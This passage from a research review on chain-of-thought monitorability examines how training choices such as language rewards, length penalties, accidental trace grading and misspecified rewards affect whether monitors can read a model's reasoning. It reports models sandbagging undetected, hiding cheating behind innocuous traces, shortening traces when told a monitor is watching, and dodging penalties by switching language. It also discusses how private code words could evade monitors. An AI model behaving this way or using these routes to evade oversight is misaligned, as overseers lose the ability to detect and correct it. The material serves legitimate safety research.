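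Other groups have found the same mismatch. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso probed the last token before the trace and report that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that, across nine models and seven benchmarks, a model's internal commitment matches the answer in its text on only 61.9% of steps.

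Boppana and colleagues also checked whether changes of direction in the text, such as backtracking or sudden realisations, were performative. They separated out R1's traces on MMLU-Redux in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. In these, about 1 step in 50 was a change of direction, compared with about 1 in 22 in the others. *Reasoning Theater* concludes that these changes signal genuine uncertainty. The counts support a weaker claim, because the confident traces still had them at a little under half the rate of the others. The timing was also inconsistent. On easy questions, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's confidence, while in gpt-oss changes of direction tended to come before the shift. These patterns varied with the settings of the analysis.

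A monitor can therefore give some weight to an expression of doubt, as Kou and colleagues' results for "wait" also suggest, without assuming that the model was still undecided at that point. The risk that it had already decided is greatest when the decision is easy for it. If it settles on following a planted hint before writing the first word, the whole trace could be fluent, conventional reasoning towards the hinted answer.

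### Computation behind meaningless text

An extreme version of this problem is a trace that contains no reasoning at all but still improves the answer. Baherwani and colleagues define *invisible reasoning* as computation that affects the answer but leaves no interpretable trace in the text. They tested 13 leading models on arithmetic and multiplication problems. The models had to answer immediately, either with nothing before the answer or after a fixed piece of filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 100. Some of the results were:

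| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, without → with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The filler was identical for every question, so its entropy, its mutual information with the prompt, and the bound on hidden content are all zero. Several models still did better with the filler. The bound covers the information in the words but doesn't limit what a model computes while processing them.

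This is also why template collapse is poor evidence that a model has stopped working on the case in front of it.

It is unclear how the filler helps. More tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, and in Qwen3-235B a probe could increasingly recover the correct answer from the activations across the filler. But in one multiplication test, the benefit remained when the researchers prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question, so the gain there can't have come from extra computation on that particular problem. The choice of filler also mattered, and filler that helped one model often didn't help another.

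Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether filler could help a model pursue a second goal. They told the model to multiply two numbers, but to reply "N/A" whenever the product met a certain condition, such as being odd. The model had to check the condition without writing the product. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's success on the easiest condition from 33.5% to 44.5% without making its ordinary multiplication less accurate, but made no significant difference on two harder conditions. Qwen3-235B's success on the easiest condition rose from 0% to 98.8%, but it got many more ordinary multiplications wrong, so it had probably learned a shortcut.

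These are small effects on artificial problems, and ordinary written reasoning helps far more. The researchers supplied the filler, and they don't claim that any model has used it to get past a monitor. They also didn't test natural reasoning text as filler, so it's unknown whether "Let me double-check this" gives a model the same benefit as counting to 100. If it does, a phrase could be useful to the model for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

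Reinforcement learning did not strengthen the effect. Baherwani and colleagues let Qwen3-235B write its own filler and rewarded only correct answers to multiplication problems. Within about 30 training steps, the filler narrowed to the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. It raised the model's chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts by only about one percentage point. On this small scale, training produced a very uniform style with hardly any benefit.

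### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a deployed model whose reasoning has become less visible than its predecessor's. OpenAI's system card attributes most of the drop in monitorability to shorter traces, including more that are empty or nearly empty, so uniform phrasing is not the main cause. Short traces often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. On several tests, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closes when both write long traces of similar length.

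Astra can leave more out because it needs to write less. The card gives several measures of this and of its control over what it does write, some from OpenAI and some from the UK AI Security Institute:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without a trace (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about their form or content (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
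| Samples that obeyed such an instruction (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate underperformance that a trace monitor caught after the model was told to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the figure of 30.9 minutes. Even so, the rise in control is striking, since every leading model scored low in OpenAI's March tests.

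Astra's reported looped design is one possible cause. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as replying that the depth of Astra's computation before each token is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If the figure is right, Astra still has to use the text to work through a long chain of dependent steps, which fits the hidden mathematics test result.

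But architecture can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its trace. That control grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without a trace. OpenAI's November study found that better base models can also do more without a trace. Whatever the mix of causes, Astra's decline is mainly due to less reasoning having to appear in the text, and a more varied style would not bring the missing reasoning back.

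Wording plays a smaller part. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. The monitor missed more of Astra's cases even when both models' traces were short and similar in length. OpenAI notes that this isn't necessarily deliberate. On some health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave reasons that seemed unrelated to that opinion. The UK institute also found Astra's style more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear, though it could generally follow the reasoning. This evidence suggests that a monitor is more likely to be misled by a conventional-sounding justification than by a code.

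Astra also behaved differently when told it was being monitored. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that saw only its reasoning trace caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that such a monitor was reading its trace, without asking it to evade the monitor, the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks. Astra's traces were much shorter, and some successful attacks had no trace.

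A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of those attacks, since breaking into a server is hard to mistake for anything else. Deliberate underperformance leaves no such evidence, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like any other wrong answer. OpenAI ran the first layer of its production monitoring on full records in which Astra and Sol had deliberately failed questions about dangerous knowledge. That layer caught almost none of the deliberate failures from either model, even when nobody had told the models to avoid detection.

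## Which training choices change the phrasing, and what do they do to monitoring?

Developers can change a model's phrasing on purpose, by rewarding a property of the trace such as its language or length. They can also change it by accident, because rewarding the answer affects the trace too. Either kind of reward can make traces easier to read without making them easier to monitor, and some experiments measured only one of these effects.

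### Rewarding a single language

R1-Zero's developers blamed its mixing of English and Chinese on its base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly those two. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward they used to discourage mixing in R1 as

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

The language reward was the fraction of words in a trace that matched the problem's language, and it was added directly to the rest of the reward. On an English problem, a trace with 190 English words and 10 Chinese ones would earn a language reward of 0.95.

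GRPO can magnify this small bonus. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, eight of the traces are entirely in English, and the other eight are 98% English. Because every answer is correct, only the language share affects the advantages. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the all-English traces get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Correct and incorrect answers would get the same advantages in a group where half the answers were wrong. The pressure to use one language is therefore greatest on questions the model already answers correctly every time.

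To measure how the language reward affects performance, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without it. Without the reward, the traces mixed languages more and more as training continued. The reward kept them consistent, left mathematics scores about the same, and lowered coding scores slightly. This loss was much smaller than in the Ukrainian experiment, where a similar reward cut a Llama model's accuracy gain by about half. Nobody measured whether R1's traces became easier to monitor. A person who reads only English would clearly benefit, but a monitor model that reads both languages might gain nothing.

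DeepSeek also trained R1 with a safety reward model that scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, which could teach a model to keep unsafe-looking thoughts out of its trace. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer. The online review *open weight training practices and implications for cot* describes a recipe that trained traces heavily against a reward model that turned out to score long traces higher.

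### Length penalties

Long traces are slow and expensive, so developers often train models to write less. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of doing this on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

- *ThinkPrune* cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens and rewards it only if the answer is already there and correct. Responses that are already short feel no pressure.
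- *L1* states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
- A *group length penalty* compares responses to the same problem. The shortest response gets a bonus if it is correct, and the longest gets a penalty. Wrong answers never earn a bonus for being short.

The researchers trained on 2,223 competition mathematics problems and then tested whether a monitor could detect from the trace that something in the prompt had swayed the answer. In one test, the prompt revealed the user's opinions. In the other, a medical question included a sentence saying that most doctors or colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer.

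Traces up to 70% shorter still revealed the influence of a user's opinions, and no model's g-mean² score fell by more than 0.08. On the medical questions, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, except under L1 with a target of 512 tokens, where all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Scores tended to fall further in models whose traces training had shortened more, relative to their original length (a correlation of 0.68). The results don't fit well with the explanation that very short traces have no room to mention the influence. Under the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

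The wording of the shortened traces helps explain the failures. In Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the trace ignored the planted sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the sentence but changed its role, making a clinical argument for the wrong answer and adding that colleagues "correctly identify" it. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A monitor that searched for the word "colleagues" would still find it, but the text presents the colleagues as agreeing with the model rather than persuading it.

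Faithfulness declined more than monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by asking other models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, with and without its trace for the original question. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, the trace provides 10 of the 30 possible points of improvement, or a third. This fraction fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently.

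In one test, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records. Before length training, it answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces listed glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in about half of its attempts on prediabetic patients and a quarter of those on patients with normal glucose. Its traces still listed prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, although its answers no longer followed that reasoning.

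A length penalty can also change the language a model reasons in. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Perhaps this worked because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter would miss most of them.

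### When does a reward on the trace cause hiding?

A grader that reads the reasoning trace can reward or penalize what a model is planning, which is riskier than rewarding only the trace's length or language. In 2025, for example, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for reasoning about cheating, which led it to hide its intent and keep cheating, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues note.

Not every reward on the trace has this effect, and a framework from 2026 tries to predict which ones will. It divides the reward into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that depends only on the text of the trace. The answer reward favours whatever computation produces a good answer. The trace reward favours certain words. Trouble arises when those words can't describe that computation:

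| Relation between the rewards | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In conflict: no high-scoring text can describe the computation that the answer needs | Tests that reward cheating, with a penalty for writing about it | Gets worse |
| Independent: some high-scoring text describes it accurately | A reward for writing in capital letters | No change |
| Aligned: writing high-scoring text requires better reasoning | A reward for logically sound steps | Stays the same or improves |

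A model rewarded for capitals can still write "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS", so the monitor loses nothing.

The researchers tested the framework in two environments. In one, the model wrote code with a backdoor, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips and reported the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. In the coin task, one conflicting reward, a length penalty, led the model to use abbreviations too ambiguous to interpret. The models also had more difficulty satisfying conflicting rewards, which may be why some earlier attempts to produce hidden reasoning failed.

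Under this framework, a language reward is independent if the model can reason equally well in the required language. If the model reasons better in English, as is often true of models that revert to English, the rewards partly conflict. Sullivan and Koller's theorem on drift and reward can't establish which case applies, because the drift it requires may occur entirely in the answers.

The framework is most useful when a developer knows what the answer reward favours. That is hard to know when a model has found an unexpected way to cheat, which is when monitoring matters most.

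### Accidental grading

Even developers who try not to grade reasoning traces have done so by mistake. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had given traces to graders, the language models whose scores feed into the reward, while training several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found the error by building a detector and running it on past training.

OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little harm, because seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score.

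Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. A rare but important change is still possible. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes only those. The affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so it would penalize 15 attempts in a million (the review gives 150, an arithmetic slip). The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish, and neither of OpenAI's checks would detect this.

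The effect of so few examples depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Even a tiny fraction of a very large run could exceed the amount of training in most published experiments. OpenAI's own experiments are partly reassuring, because all but one put pressure on more traces than the accident did, and the properties OpenAI tracked did not change much. But a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear faster than those properties. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed such evidence.

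Anthropic has disclosed similar errors. One exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier one affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of training. Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the largest error. A sample that size would include at least one case of that error 99.98% of the time, but the chance would be at most about 1% for the smaller error.

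Training can still put some pressure on traces when graders see only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces too. A safe-looking trace can also make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

### A wrong reward on the answer

A badly designed answer reward can produce cheating that never shows in the trace. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One model of each pair got a reward that matched its instructions, and the other got a reward for doing something else. They used three open models and three tasks:

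- Write a response within a word limit. The wrong reward favoured exceeding it.
- Score two responses that people had liked equally. The wrong reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
- Write a program that passes every test. The wrong reward favoured passing some tests and failing others.

The models learned to do what the wrong reward favoured in 87% of cases on average, but a monitor reading their traces caught only 18% of those cases. On the first task, some responses were three times the permitted length, while the traces contained reasoning about how to stay within the limit. In some of the coding runs, the traces shrank to stock phrases such as "Output code".

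When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the scores fell further for two of the three models, so contradictory instructions were not the only cause of the drop. The third model became easier to monitor because its traces listed the many topics the response would cover, which let the monitor predict a long response. A stronger monitor helped a little on the length and coding tasks but not on the judging task, where the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

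The results are stronger evidence that this kind of cheating is hard to see than that training removed visible signs of it. Monitorability was low throughout, and none of the three tricks needs much written reasoning. For example, a model can keep writing after it reaches a word limit.

Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the traces more revealing. They showed a language model some attempts with high and low rewards and had it guess what the reward favoured. It produced eight descriptions, and they kept the one that most increased an untrained model's reward. They then restarted training with this description in the prompt for half of the attempts, but updated the model as if the description had not been there. The model therefore learned to bring up the reward unprompted. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

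| Task | Cheating, ordinary → with description | Score for detecting cheating | Score for detecting the wrong reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word limit | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |

The coding traces now contained lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution". From these, the monitor could tell which reward the model had trained on, but it was much less able to pick out the programs that counted as cheating. Part of the gap is due to the scoring, which counts a program that fails every test as honest even if the model was trying to cheat. But the monitor also can't use an admission that is the same in every trace to tell one attempt from another. It also raised more false alarms about honestly trained models, especially on the judging task.

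### Rewarding traces for being informative

Anwar and colleagues can reward traces for carrying information about the model's output without knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and no monitor takes part in the training. One step works as follows:

1. For a prompt *x*, the model writes *n* traces *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, each followed by an output *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ.
2. The model computes how probable each output would have been after each of the *n* traces.
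3. Each trace earns a reward for making its own output more probable than the average trace does.
4. Training caps the rewards of the most informative traces in the group, so that it concentrates on the others.
5. A separate penalty limits how far the outputs that follow a given trace can move from those of the original model.

The reward in the third step is

*r*ᵢ = (1/length of *o*ᵢ) × [ ln π(*o*ᵢ|*x*,*z*ᵢ) − ln( (1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ|*x*,*z*ₖ) ) ]

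Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If all four traces used a template that fits every output, the output would be equally probable after each of them, and the reward would be 0 because knowing the trace would not help a reader predict the output.

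One of the three models with degraded traces, GPT-OSS-120B, had lost some monitorability through a length penalty. On graduate-level science questions, the method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. Accuracy on two other benchmarks stayed the same or improved. Another model had learned to conceal product defects from customers through training on fabricated documents about monitoring. It denied defects in 55.6% of conversations before training with the method and 24.5% afterward, and the share of these denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

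The remaining model had trained against a monitor, and usually cheated on programming tests without saying so. This experiment has the most useful comparisons:

| Further training | Cheating | Correct programs | Cheating caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the penalty on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
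| Reward for longer traces only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Longer traces alone hardly helped the monitor, although they were about as long as those from the full method. Most of the gain in correct programs came from the model writing different traces that already led it to honest code. Monitoring and behaviour therefore improved together, which is good for a developer but makes it harder to tell how much more transparent the model became. Anwar and colleagues have not established whether the gains would last through further training or hold for a model trying to evade a monitor.

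### Could this reward a private code?

The reward for informative traces is the same whether a model states its choice in plain English or in code words. Suppose a model writes honest programs half the time and cheats the other half. It could write "I'll solve the general case" before honest programs and "I'll hard-code the expected results" before cheating. It could also write "Let me check" before honest programs and "Let me verify" before cheating. In a group with two attempts of each kind, every trace earns ln 2 (about 0.69) before dividing by length under either system, even though an ordinary reader would learn nothing from the second.

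The penalty on changed outputs is what favours plain English. It uses the χ² divergence, which for a given trace is

χ² = Σ (new probability)² / (old probability) − 1

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. If the original model was equally likely to cheat after "check" and "verify", making each phrase a perfect signal gives 1²/0.5 − 1 = 1. The plain sentences cost nothing if the original model already did what they announce.

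Anwar and colleagues allowed an average divergence of 0.4 in the programming experiment and 0.5 or 1 in others. A limit of 1 would barely permit the perfect code in this example. A limit of 0.4 would permit a weaker one, in which the model cheats 82% of the time after "verify" and 18% after "check". The penalty therefore discourages a new code without ruling it out. Another obstacle is that the reward for information directly updates only the tokens of the trace, while a new code also requires the model to respond to them differently.

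A bigger gap is that the penalty preserves the original meanings of words, including any private meanings the model already uses as a code. If the model always cheated after writing "Let me verify" before this training began, keeping the habit would incur no penalty, and the reward would reinforce it.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which introduced the estimate behind this reward, shows that such information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor also has to extract it. In the experiments, monitors not trained on these models' phrasing caught more cheating, so much of the added information must have been in a form they could read, though not necessarily all of it.

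### Style, performance and monitorability compared

| Training choice | Style | Performance | Monitorability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language reward (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Keeps to one language | Same in mathematics, slightly lower in coding | Not measured |
| Entropy-preserving methods (Jin and colleagues) | Usually more varied | About the same average accuracy | Not measured |
| Length pressure (Lewis-Lim and colleagues) | Up to 75% shorter | Answers usually less consistent | Mostly intact, lower after heavy shortening |
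| Wrong reward on the answer (Yan and Hewitt) | Ordinary talk about the task, or a stock phrase | High on the wrong reward, low on the real task | Low |
| Describing the reward (Yan and Hewitt) | States what the reward favours | Cheating falls slightly on average | Higher, with more false alarms |
| Reward for informative traces (Anwar and colleagues) | Longer in some tasks, shorter in others | Same or better on two benchmarks | Higher |

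There are no monitoring results for the two training choices aimed most directly at style. A developer could fill that gap with little effort by running an existing set of monitorability tests on models trained with and without the language reward.

### Clear text and informative text

Even a trace in plain English may not show a reader which parts mattered. In a geometry example from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup," and later, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The first remark had no effect on the model's probability of reaching its final answer. The second exposed a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

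The researchers measure a step's importance by its advantage, meaning the change in the probability of the final answer when the step is added. To estimate it, they restarted the model 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached the same answer. They count a step as consequential if it very probably moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, which used mathematics problems and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

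Language models were poor at finding these steps from the text. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Models trained on the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55 to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the achievable limit. In traces that ended in a correct answer, 8 to 16% were, against a limit of about 72%. Du and colleagues caution that part of this difference may be spurious, because the consequential step in a wrong-answer trace is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

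A step with no measured advantage can still be necessary. If a model would always work out a certain subtotal, writing it down doesn't change the expected result, but skipping it might. The measure also doesn't show whether a trace would help a monitor. When the researchers added a hint to a set of ethical questions, the share of traces with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, because the hint had mostly determined the answer in advance. A trace that mentioned the hint would still give a monitor the information it needed.

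Resampling takes too much compute for routine monitoring. A trace of 300 steps would need 15,000 new completions, so in practice a monitor has to estimate each step's importance from its wording.
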